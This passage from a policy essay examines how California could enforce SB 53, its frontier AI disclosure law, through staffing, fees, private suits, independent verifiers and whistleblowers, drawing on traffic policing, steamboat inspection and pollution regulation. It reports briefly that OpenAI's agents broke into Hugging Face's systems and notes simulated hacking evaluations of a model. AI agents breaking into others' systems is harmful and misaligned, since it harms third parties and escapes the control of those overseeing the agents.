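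Other parts of the report help the watchdog's case. The model completed 80 percent of the scenarios in simulated hacking exercises, and OpenAI wrote that these results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at a federal agency saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours of analysis. Neither finding settles whether the model crossed OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI had not defined it precisely. A company that had published less would have been much harder to accuse.

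OpenAI has the better argument on one point, because it stated its interpretation when it released the model, before anyone had complained. But its position is weaker because it wrote the ambiguous sentence itself and could have amended it first. If a developer can resolve every ambiguity in its own favor on release day, its framework constrains it very little.

California's attorney general has not announced any action over the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, so outsiders can't tell whether he rejected it, is still considering it, or had no staff to review it in February. A developer sued later over a similar lapse might cite that case as a comparable violation that the state ignored. The state could reply that it had found no violation, and the developer would have trouble getting the files it needed to check that claim.

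The choice of target here began with the Midas Project, which had campaigned against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit business. OpenAI had also subpoenaed the group in 2025 during its litigation with Musk. An office that relies on complaints may inherit the priorities of the people who send them, though this history doesn't make the complaint wrong.

### The states and OpenAI

Officials had begun pursuing OpenAI before its agents attacked anyone. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a multistate investigation of possible harm to users, which became public as the company prepared to sell shares. The same month, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at risk. The Florida Attorney General's Office called it the first such suit by a state.

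The attack prompted many more states to act. On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, in a letter released by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They also asked the company to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that the testing was safe, and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers. On August 24, Alabama went further and issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

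California served its own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. Duball connects it, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, with reports that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware then served an investigative subpoena, about a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company.

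All 15 officials who signed the August letter are Republicans, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware are Democrats, so partisan hostility probably doesn't explain the whole series. Publicity is a more plausible motive. Several signers sought higher office in 2026, including Paxton, who ran for the U.S. Senate, and an inquiry into a famous company gets more attention than one into an obscure company. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so officials who cared only about the danger would also have started with OpenAI.

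The states have looked at Meta as well as OpenAI. In November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, who had signed the August letter, opened a multistate investigation into whether Meta's AI assistant reads people's messages without permission, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*.

The 15 states relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws. These general laws apply to far more conduct than SB 53 does and give officials more freedom to choose a target. Repealing a dormant disclosure law would barely reduce that freedom.

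### Claims of political targeting

Some officials have targeted AI companies for openly political reasons. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had supposedly ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism, though Microsoft's had reportedly declined to produce a ranking. He suggested that the rankings might be a deceptive business practice under state law.

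A more serious dispute began in February 2026 over Anthropic's refusal to let the U.S. military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company was known to have received before. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco found that the company was likely to prove the government had retaliated against it for its public criticism. Her ruling was preliminary, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

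The label was suspicious partly because it was new, much as the lack of earlier prosecutions helped Gonzalez. But officials had also attacked the company in public, and courts rarely get such direct evidence. Without that evidence, even repeated action against one company is hard to interpret. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to shut off two of its models to users abroad, citing national security. Few companies have models powerful enough to prompt such an order, so Anthropic was a likely target whatever officials thought of it. Because of the earlier dispute, the order might still look like a second act of revenge.

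None of these disputes involved a frontier AI disclosure law. California has announced no case under SB 53, so nobody has had reason to accuse the attorney general of using the law against a critic.

### The most serious case first

An office with eight posts can't sue everyone. If it can bring only a few cases, it should start with the violation that caused or risked the most harm, since that case protects the most people and does the most to warn other companies. This will often mean suing a famous and wealthy company, because those companies train the most powerful models. When OpenAI objects that California's suit singles it out, the attorney general can answer that some company has to be first, and that OpenAI was an obvious candidate because of the scale on which its agents attacked another company's systems.

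A biased official would give the same answer. One way to tell a biased official from an impartial one is to check whether the office ranked its priorities before it knew which company would be the top target. An attorney general who announced in January that he would give priority to unauthorized intrusions, and sued over one in November, is more credible than one who first announced that priority on the day he sued. A subpoena that arrives a week after a company's chief executive criticizes the governor also deserves more suspicion than one that arrives a week after an intrusion.

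Settlement terms may be better evidence of bias than the choice of defendant. An office that cares about the violation will ask for better monitoring, the missing reports or a penalty in proportion to the harm. Vullo allegedly wanted insurers to drop a political group, which had nothing to do with making their policies lawful. If California offered to settle with a developer on the condition that it stop funding a political campaign, that offer would be stronger evidence of bias than any count of cases.

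If a second developer's agents later carry out a similar attack and the attorney general has staff available, he should investigate that developer too, or have a reason not to that he would accept from another official. With so few developers, it could take years for a similar enough case to arise.

The attorney general's annual reports on whistleblower complaints under SB 53, due starting in January 2027, will give a little of the missing information. They must be anonymized, so they may not identify the companies that employees complained about. But if a report showed forty complaints in a year when the office acted on one, outsiders would at least know how much choice the office had in whom to pursue.

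## How an AI regulator differs from traffic police

Police stop only a few of the drivers who speed on a given day, yet people still regard speed limits as valid law. This supports light enforcement of SB 53 only if light enforcement works on the roads for reasons that also apply to AI developers.

The courts also accept patchy traffic enforcement, and their best-known explanation comes from an employment case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). Anup Engquist lost her job at a state laboratory in a reorganization. A jury found that officials had treated her worse than similar employees for "arbitrary, vindictive or malicious reasons" and awarded her $425,000 on this and other claims. The Supreme Court ruled against her, 6 to 3, holding that public employees cannot bring a claim of unequal treatment unless they allege discrimination against a group.

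Chief Justice John Roberts illustrated the point with an officer on a busy highway where many people speed and nothing distinguishes them. If the officer tickets only one driver, that driver has no claim, even if the officer can't explain the choice. The driver would have a claim if the officer made the choice because of race or sex.

Roberts also explained why the homeowner in *Olech* had been able to sue. The village had asked her for 33 feet of land and her neighbors for 15, a measurable difference for which it needed a rational reason. Some duties in SB 53 are similarly easy to check, such as publishing a transparency report, but deciding whether the report fairly summarizes a risk assessment requires judgment.

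Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Engquist*, thought the traffic officer did have a rational reason, since he couldn't stop everyone. An attorney general facing five developers in breach can't give that reason as easily, because he can at least write to all five. But lower courts have applied *Engquist* to prosecutors' decisions about whom to charge, so a developer that objected to being singled out would probably still lose.

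### The expected fine for a driver and a developer

The economist Gary Becker said he began thinking about crime when he was late for a student's oral exam and had to choose between paying for a parking lot and risking a ticket on the street. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumes that people weigh an offense like any other choice. If they are indifferent to risk, they compare what they would gain with the expected penalty:

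expected penalty = *p* × *f*

*p* is the probability of a sanction and *f* is its size in money. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) applies the same rule to companies, so a firm complies if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty.

A driver with 20 miles of highway ahead of her considers driving at 75 miles an hour instead of the legal 65. She would save about two and a half minutes, worth 82 cents if she values her time at $20 an hour. If police ticket one such trip in 500 and the fine is $250, the expected fine is 50 cents, so speeding pays. But if a ticket would also raise her insurance bills by $400 over the next few years, her expected cost is $650 ÷ 500, or $1.30, and she does better to keep to the limit. If the state then halves its patrols and her chance of a ticket falls to one in 1,000, the expected cost drops to 65 cents and speeding pays again.

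A large frontier developer faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation of SB 53. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of a securities filing. At that rate, the maximum penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue. For a driver who earns $60,000 a year, a fine equal to the same share of income would be about 90 cents.

Suppose a company of that size has promised in its framework to finish a risk assessment before each release, and the assessment needs one more day. If the new model would bring in 5 percent of the company's revenue, waiting a day costs about $9 million in sales. If the state has a 10 percent chance of discovering the breach, suing and winning the maximum of $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. The maximum would have to be more than $90 million for the fine alone to deter the company. Lost sales are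 not the same as lost profit, and Anthropic had an operating loss that quarter, but the lost sales are about 90 times the expected fine, so this doesn't matter much.

In principle, a government can offset a low probability of punishment with a high penalty. Halving the probability *p* and doubling the penalty *f* leaves the expected penalty unchanged and saves money on police. Becker thought this explained why some countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly. California's legislators instead cut SB 53's maximum penalty and, at first, probably funded nobody to enforce the law.

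### Costs and motives outside the formula

Drivers also slow down because they don't want to crash or lose their license. Losing a license hurts rich and poor drivers about equally, whereas a fixed fine hurts poor drivers more. SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to hold a license, so California can't punish a violation by suspending one.

Even repeated violations would cost a developer little. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists the breaches for which the state can seek a penalty, and one careless release could combine several of them. But 20 violations in a year, each with the maximum penalty, would cost Anthropic about two and a half hours of revenue.

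An injunction could cost the company far more than the fine. If a court used the Unfair Competition Law to keep the model in the example above off the market for a month, the company would lose about $280 million in sales. But the attorney general needs lawyers to seek an injunction, so a budget cut weakens both threats.

Reputation may matter more than a fine to a company that sells to banks and hospitals. But customers can't react to a breach that nobody has found, so the loss of reputation, like a fine, depends on the probability of detection. Publicity can replace a fine only when outsiders can discover the breach without the state's help.

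Some companies report honestly even when it isn't in their financial interest. Heyes notes that statistical studies of self-reporting typically predict some reports even without enforcement, and he suggests that managers, employees or customers may be unwilling to tolerate dishonesty. A company can also be less cautious than Becker's formula predicts, because the person who breaks the rule seldom pays the fine. A speeding driver pays her own ticket, but a manager who rushes out a model may earn a bonus while the shareholders pay the penalty. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) argues that fines often fail to deter large corporations partly because responsibility is so spread out that officials struggle to identify anyone to hold accountable.

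### Oregon's state troopers

In January 2003, Oregon voters rejected a tax increase. The next month the state laid off 35 percent of the troopers who patrolled its roads. DeAngelo and Hansen (2014), in *Life and Death in the Fast Lane*, used the layoffs to measure how much traffic police affect safety. This is usually difficult because a place with many crashes may hire more police, which can make it seem that police don't help. Oregon's layoffs came solely from a budget shortfall, so they didn't reflect a change in how dangerous the roads were.

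DeAngelo and Hansen compared Oregon with places that had not laid off their troopers. They chose one comparison group by geography and another by statistical methods, and both gave similar results. Troopers wrote far fewer tickets after the layoffs, and injuries and deaths rose significantly. A working version of the study put the increase at 10 to 20 percent and found the largest effects in good weather outside cities, where state police do most of their patrolling. The published version estimates that $309,000 of spending on state police prevents one highway death. Federal transportation officials at the time valued preventing a death at about $9 million, so by that measure the layoffs cost far more than they saved.

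Oregon drivers had been used to speed limits for decades, and nearly two-thirds of the troopers were still at work. If a partial cut did that much damage, habit alone is unlikely to sustain a disclosure law that is less than a year old. But the increase was far too small to suggest that compliance had collapsed, so most drivers presumably carried on much as before. The study is good evidence that enforcement matters at the margin, but it can't show what happens when enforcement stops completely, because that didn't happen in Oregon.

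Portland, the state's largest city, later came closer to trying it. Its police bureau dismantled almost its entire traffic division from 2021, and then told the public. BikePortland's *Portland Police Bureau officer admits traffic enforcement messaging was politically motivated* (2023) quotes a sergeant who told a press conference that the city had "very, very low numbers of police officers patrolling our streets". He described himself as the bureau's only full-time traffic unit.

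Any agency short of money is tempted to complain in public, which may help it win a bigger budget but also lets people know that they are unlikely to be caught. California's Department of Justice made a mild complaint of this kind when it told legislators that it could not implement SB 53 without more money. A developer's lawyers can easily find that statement in a bill analysis, whereas drivers may miss a press conference about police staffing.

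### Feature by feature

| Feature | Speed limits | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated parties | Millions of drivers | A handful of large developers |
| Detecting a breach | Radar or a camera | Easy for a missing document, hard for a false one |
| Standard | A number on a sign | Mostly each company's own promises |
| Time per case | Usually minutes | Probably years |
| Skill needed | Basic police training | Lawyers and AI specialists |
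| Small penalties to learn from | Frequent | None so far |
| Harm | Many separate crashes | Possibly one very large disaster |
| Power of the regulated party | Usually little | Money, lawyers and lobbyists |

The most important difference is that an AI regulator has more trouble detecting violations. A traffic officer with a radar gun has all the evidence needed to write a ticket, and the driver's intentions don't matter. Outsiders can notice a missing transparency report just as easily, but they can't tell an honest report from one that leaves out the worst test result. Late amendments to the California bill made such cases harder to prove. According to the Assembly analysis, the ban on false or misleading statements no longer covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An investigator therefore needs evidence of what the company knew, usually internal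 messages or a witness.

Companies can also make themselves harder to inspect. Heyes calls this investing in "uninspectability" and gives the example of American pollution inspectors, who had to begin outside a plant's fence. A factory could make their sensors less effective by buying more land and moving the fence outward. An AI developer can do something similar by keeping a model in-house, because a transparency report is due only when the company releases a new model. The state would then receive a confidential summary of the risks, but the public would receive no information.

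The standard in an AI disclosure law is much less clear than a speed limit. The Carnegie study by Ziosi and her co-authors, published in November 2026, still treats as an open question how detailed a safety framework should be. An equivalent speed law would let each driver choose her own limit, post it on her car and change it whenever she liked, provided she published her reasons within 30 days. Police could enforce such a law, but they would have to read the limit posted on each car before deciding whether it was going too fast.

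Traffic cases are also cheap. Over four nights in March 2025, about two dozen agencies around Portland stopped 1,213 drivers, wrote 730 citations and gave 925 warnings, according to BikePortland's *Police have made 85 traffic arrests in our region since Friday night* (2025). California's Department of Justice proposed a gambling team whose lawsuits would each cost an estimated $1.7 million to $3.3 million. If an SB 53 case cost as much, suing over a single violation would cost the state more than it could win.

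California moved quickly against OpenAI by the standards of corporate litigation. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the attorney general announced a formal investigation in August, the month after the attack became public. But the case did not begin until mid-November and may last years, even though OpenAI had admitted that the attack took place.

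A shortage of skill causes different failures from a shortage of staff. An inexperienced trooper with a working radar gun still gets the right speed, but New York City's inspectors missed most of the potential violations that the state comptroller's staff found in the same companies' hiring audits. An unskilled inspector can therefore do harm by approving a bad report, which the company can then show to customers. California also has to compete with AI companies for people who know the subject. One contributor to the Carnegie study has since joined Cal OES, but another now works at Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

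Drivers learn what police will tolerate from frequent small penalties, and courts settle what the rules mean by hearing a steady supply of disputes. By contrast, no court has interpreted SB 53, and the attorney general has not said whether he accepts OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Developers may receive no guidance on the act until the first penalty is imposed.

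The harm from speeding is spread over thousands of crashes a year, so a state that lays off troopers can see the result within a year or two. DeAngelo and Hansen could detect the effect of layoffs only because there were enough crashes to count. If California cut its SB 53 staff, it might see no effect for a decade and then suffer a single disaster, and researchers would struggle to show that the cut had caused it. Speeding drivers also have a reason to be careful even without police, because they risk their own lives, whereas a careless developer mostly endangers strangers.

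Finally, few drivers can outspend the police, but a large company can make a case too expensive for a government with fewer resources. *Profitable Misconduct* makes this point and adds that politicians may protect a company they consider important. William Reilly, who ran the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the first President Bush, said that companies and others challenged four out of every five of his decisions in court. Heyes describes a model by the economist John Kambhu in which firms can spend money either on obeying a rule or on lawyers to reduce the fine. In that model, firms may obey a stricter rule less, because a larger potential fine makes good lawyers a better investment.

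### What the two have in common

Enforcers of speed limits and disclosure laws both come to tolerate small violations. British police guidance suggests acting only when a driver exceeds the limit by 10 percent plus 2 miles an hour, so a driver doing 34 in a 30 zone can expect no action. Similarly, a regulator with eight posts will sensibly ignore a transparency report that is two days late or a risk summary that is slightly short on detail.

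A speed limit sign shows the legal limit no matter how many drivers exceed it, and the margin above it stays roughly the same. A disclosure law has no comparable fixed standard, so if the state accepts a two-page summary from one developer, its rivals may treat two pages as the standard and submit one and a half the next year. To stop this, the regulator has to say publicly what it will not accept, even if it penalizes nobody.

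Both also depend on visible enforcement. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced the violation rate across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, so most of the reduction came from the regulator's reputation. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect, and a fine did more than an inspection. This evidence suggests that a private warning letter from California to one developer would achieve little, while one successful case could influence the whole industry.

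The suit against OpenAI is visible, and the California Department of Justice's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. However, the attorney general sued under general laws, after the victim had already discovered the attack. Other developers can conclude that California will act when their agents break into someone else's systems, but they have learned much less about whether anyone checks their reports.

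### Whether a few companies are easier to watch

California arguably doesn't need anything like a police force, because it has only a few large developers to supervise and one competent analyst could read everything they publish in a month. There is also evidence that companies obey regulators who rarely punish them.

The economist Winston Harrington described this puzzle in 1988. The EPA and its state counterparts rarely pursued the violations they found, and their penalties were small compared with the cost of complying, yet companies complied much of the time. Heyes repeats Harrington's figures for Connecticut, where officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year and penalized 21 of them, with an average fine of $221. The expected fine for a recorded violation was therefore less than $6. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) note the same pattern in income tax, customs, antitrust and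 workplace safety.

Harrington's explanation was that a regulator can get more compliance from a small penalty by treating companies according to their record. Suppose a pollution filter costs $15,000 a year to run and the largest possible fine is $10,000. If an inspector visits every year and fines every violation, a plant saves money by never running the filter. Suppose instead that the inspector keeps two lists. A plant on the good list pays nothing for a violation but moves to the bad list. A plant on the bad list pays $10,000 if it commits another violation and returns to the good list if it complies.

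The cheapest plan now is to leave the filter off while the plant is on the good list and run it while the plant is on the bad one. This costs $15,000 every two years, or $7,500 a year on average, instead of $10,000 a year in fines. The plant obeys the law half the time and never pays a penalty, so an outsider who looked only at the fines would think it was complying for no reason.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the theory in a laboratory, with participants who moved between two such lists. As the theory predicts, people broke the rules more often when compliance cost more and less often when complying was likely to get them off the bad list. But their behavior changed less sharply than it would have if they had calculated exactly.

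This method seems to suit frontier AI in one respect, since the state will deal with the same few companies for years, but the amounts of money involved are a problem. In the example of the company that saves $9 million by skipping the last day of an assessment, the two lists would have an effect only if the state left companies on the good list alone for more than eight releases on average. Otherwise, freedom from penalties would not be worth the $9 million it costs to regain. Even then, the company would finish its assessment for fewer than one release in nine. The state would also need to catch every violation by companies on the bad list, and SB 53 gives it no power of inspection.

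In *Regulatory Dealing*, Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman offer another explanation, that a regulator may ignore violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose a company has two plants that each need a $15,000 filter, and the maximum fine is $10,000 per plant. Under strict enforcement, the company would violate the rule at both plants and pay $20,000 in fines. If the regulator agrees to ignore one plant as long as the other complies, the company saves $5,000 by installing one filter. California could make a similar bargain by tolerating thin public reports from a developer that reported incidents promptly and frankly. But because the incident reports are confidential, outsiders would see only the thin public reports and might reasonably suspect favoritism.

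The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks, because regulators usually count a company as compliant until someone proves otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 federal audit which estimated that only 3 percent of the sites listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. An earlier survey by Heyes (1998) puts average compliance at 74 percent among British businesses with numerical limits on their discharges into water. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) mention explanations from outside economics for the compliance that remains, such as social norms, corporate culture and public pressure. Those forces probably affect AI developers, whose employees often care about safety and talk to one another.

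Norway seemed to fit the puzzle. Inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, yet serious violations were fairly rare. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) explains most of this by separating minor violations from serious ones. Officials were lax about minor violations, which were common. Serious violations were less common because companies that committed them faced a credible threat of harsh punishment.

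Minor, visible breaches are easier to deter because there are few AI developers. A transparency report might cost a company $50,000 to write, and with so few companies to check, somebody will notice if it is missing. Even a one-in-ten chance of the maximum penalty of $1 million gives an expected fine of $100,000, so publishing is cheaper. A modest funded office can probably make that threat credible.

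The state must investigate a company in depth to find a false report. An analyst can read five safety frameworks in a few days, but checking whether five companies ran their tests as described could occupy a team of specialists for years. In Norway, companies avoided serious violations because they expected harsh punishment. Under SB 53, however, a developer that conceals a dangerous test result risks the same $1 million maximum penalty as one that publishes no report.

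## Whether money or a different design would cure the problem

People who doubt that California could catch a false safety report disagree about what to change. Some blame the budget. California's Department of Justice said it could carry out SB 53 only with extra money, and Oregon's roads became more dangerous when the state laid off troopers without changing its speed limits. Others think the problem is how the law is written. Because budgets change every year, they would prefer a law that charges companies the cost of supervising them, gives private parties a reason to enforce it, or makes breaches easier to detect.

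### Steamboats

Congress tried both approaches on steamboats. Boilers on American river boats often exploded in the 1830s, and in April 1838 an explosion on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed well over a hundred people. That July, Congress passed a law requiring owners to have boilers inspected every six months and hulls every year. The law needed little public money, because federal judges appointed the inspectors and each boat's owner paid them $5 an inspection. To help victims sue, it also required courts to treat a boiler explosion as evidence of negligence.

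The 1838 law failed in large part because of how it was drafted. It did not say what tests an inspector should carry out or what made an engineer competent. Where a port had several inspectors, an owner could pay his $5 to the least demanding one. The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), puts the toll from 1841 to 1848 at about 70 explosions and 625 deaths.

In 1852 Congress replaced this system with a real inspectorate. Nine supervising inspectors met every year to write rules. Boat owners still paid fees, but local inspectors now received salaries instead of collecting payment from the owners, so their income no longer depended on pleasing the people they inspected. Local inspectors tested each boiler with water at well above its working pressure, licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke those licenses.

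Deaths from explosions on passenger steamers fell in the following years, and historians usually give the new inspectors much of the credit. The accident record can't show how much they deserve. Most counts came from newspapers, and nobody recorded how many passengers traveled or how far, so death rates can only be guessed. Paul Paskoff argues in *Troubled Waters* (2007) that federal work to clear sunken trees from the rivers also made steamboats safer. That work would not have stopped boilers from exploding, but it makes the total number of accidents a poor measure of what the inspectors achieved. Inspection also did not prevent the worst explosion, in April 1865, when a boiler on the *Sultana* blew up and killed more than a thousand people. The boat was carrying several times its legal number of passengers.

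The record also cannot separate the effects of money from those of design, because Congress changed both in the same act. The failure of the 1838 law is more informative. Boilers kept exploding even though the law provided for private lawsuits and inspections paid for by industry, two of the remedies people now propose for AI.

### Charging the developers

New York has chosen to make developers pay. Governor Hochul signed the amendment that put the state's RAISE Act into final form on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment places the new oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must cover the cost of administering the act in "pro rata shares". From January 1,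 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has paid its share and filed a statement naming its owners and a contact.

The bill doesn't say what the shares should be in proportion to, and that choice affects how much each developer would pay. Suppose California charged developers for the $2.8 million a year that the governor proposed for SB 53 at the Department of Justice and the Office of Emergency Services. If the act covered ten large developers and they split the cost equally, each would owe $280,000 a year. With five, each would owe $560,000. The table shows five invented companies with combined revenue of $100 billion.

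| Developer | Yearly revenue | Equal share | Share by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $560,000 | $1,680,000 |
| B | $30 billion | $560,000 | $840,000 |
| C | $8 billion | $560,000 | $224,000 |
| D | $1.4 billion | $560,000 | $39,200 |
| E | $0.6 billion | $560,000 | $16,800 |

Even company E could afford an equal share, which is less than a tenth of one percent of its revenue. Charging by revenue is fairer to E but makes the regulator depend on A for 60 percent of its money. If A moved its operations elsewhere or disputed its bill in court, the regulator would have to lay off staff or ask the other four companies for more.

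An agency funded by fees would still depend on the legislature. New York's constitution forbids the state to spend its funds without an appropriation, so the state could collect developers' fees and the legislature could decline to release them. California drafts its laws the same way. An early version of AB 1405, a new law that creates a register of AI auditors, put the auditors' fees into a fund that the state could use only "upon appropriation by the Legislature", according to the text on Legiplex. California has also borrowed heavily from the fund that pays for its consumer protection suits.

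New York's fee may also not cover the lawyers who enforce the act. It covers the cost of "administering the obligations" in the act, which clearly includes the staff who read reports. But the attorney general, who works in a different department, brings the lawsuits for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the fee doesn't fund those lawsuits, New York could have a well-funded office that finds violations but no lawyers free to sue over them.

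If California copied the idea, its constitution would also limit the size of the fee. It treats a charge above the reasonable cost of regulation as a tax, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature. A fee could therefore support a modest office but not build up a large reserve for litigation.

### Private lawsuits

A legislature could instead let private people sue over missing or false disclosures. The state would spend little beyond the expense of hearing the cases, and companies could still be sued in years when enforcement budgets were cut. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and New York's act states that it creates no private right to sue.

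Who would have standing to sue depends on the court. Federal courts require a concrete injury, even when a company has broken the law. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could seek damages for that error. But in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), it had let voters sue for information they wanted in order to judge candidates, which they said a political group was legally required to publish. A hospital choosing between two AI models could make a similar argument about a missing transparency report, but nobody could do so for a missing incident report, because the public has no right to see incident reports.

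Standing to sue is easier to establish over a missing document than over a disaster that has not happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about suits that try to stop AI companies before they cause harm. A plaintiff with a right to a transparency report would only have to show that the company had failed to publish it.

State courts can let more people sue, as California's did until 2004. Anyone could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, without having lost anything. The Trevor Law Group used this rule to sue thousands of small businesses, many of them car repair shops and restaurants, mostly over minor violations, and offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. Its lawyers gave up their licenses in 2003, and the next year voters limited private suits to people who had lost money or property.

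AI developers can defend themselves better than a repair shop can, but they might still pay to end a weak case. A developer facing $3 million in legal fees for a trial would save money by settling a meritless claim for $500,000. Rivals and political opponents could also sue, and they would want the developer's internal documents more than the settlement.

Under California's Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about toxic chemicals, a private plaintiff must give officials 60 days' notice before suing, and in many cases must certify that an expert has reviewed the claim. The plaintiff can keep a quarter of any penalty. Despite the safeguards, businesses have responded to private suits by posting warnings almost everywhere, even where the danger is trivial. Developers would probably respond the same way, by adding so many general warnings to their safety reports that readers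 could not pick out the serious ones.

### Independent verification

Neither fees nor lawsuits make it much easier to discover that a company has left its worst test result out of a report. Independent verification tries to expose such omissions by giving outside experts access to the company's records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the report behind "trust but verify", favored this from the start. It warned, in a passage that ARI quotes, that "Transparency alone is insufficient". It gave the example of tobacco companies, which misled the public despite the evidence about smoking.

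Ziosi and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment say the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That overstates what the act does, since it gives officials no power to inspect anything. They also say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. They expect the state's first choices, such as how to sort incident reports by urgency, to shape how it manages AI risk for years. That is a reason to pay for good staff early, because an office that starts with weak habits will be hard to reform.

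In September 2026 California took a cautious step towards private verification with SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, so a careless company can go without an audit. But if someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, a court may take an audit into account, which gives a careful company some reason to pay for one.

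An earlier draft of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum standards for AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The legislature dropped the commission, and the Senate approved the final text 37 to 0.

SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay its verifier, at market rates, so long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That prevents the company from paying for a favorable result, but a verifier who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, suggests that this incentive matters a great deal. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned at random to some plants, paid them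 from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. In an October 15 letter to Newsom, it suggested that companies pay into a state-run fund, which would pay auditors working inside the companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*). The auditors would report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a dangerous model. OpenAI also supports in-house auditors but did not back court-ordered pauses.

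Paying auditors from a pooled fund would stop their income from depending on their clients' goodwill, much as salaries did for steamboat inspectors. Conflicts of interest would remain, because few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to.

Somebody also has to check the verifiers. SB 813 gives this job to the Government Operations Agency, which must write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their work or lose their independence, but the act appropriates no money for it. An earlier version gave the job to the Department of Justice, and the California Legislature's analysis of that version, *SB 813*, called the cost unknown but potentially significant. New York City's experience with hiring audits shows that a badly equipped checker can miss problems. A state that relies on verifiers therefore needs less expertise of its own,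 perhaps much less, but it still needs some.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement of November 18, recommends that California go further by setting baseline standards and requiring independent testing at every stage, from training to deployment. It would also let officials order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The recommendations go to a legislature that removed audits from SB 53 a year ago, and Newsom leaves office in January.

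### Employees who report violations

An employee who saw a manager delete a test result can expose a false report far more cheaply than an auditor can. But the late amendments that Winshell criticizes narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protection to staff in critical safety roles, so an engineer on the product team who saw the same deletion would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature could broaden SB 53's protection by rewriting one definition, at almost no cost to the state.

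Part of SB 53's scheme already operates without public staff. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and must update those who do every month on the company's response. This may be enough when senior managers don't know about a problem, but it is much less useful when they ordered the deletion.

Protection from retaliation only limits what an employee loses, so some laws also offer a reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A similar share of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would be at most $300,000, and only if the state sued and won. Many engineers at frontier developers earn more than that in a year and own company shares that would lose value if their report caused a scandal. Penalties would have to be much larger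 for rewards to make a difference.

The federal False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered if the government doesn't join. California could add such a clause to SB 53. It would help most when the attorney general had no lawyers to spare. But a private lawyer might not think a share of a $1 million penalty is worth years of work against a company with a very large legal budget.

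### Automatic penalties

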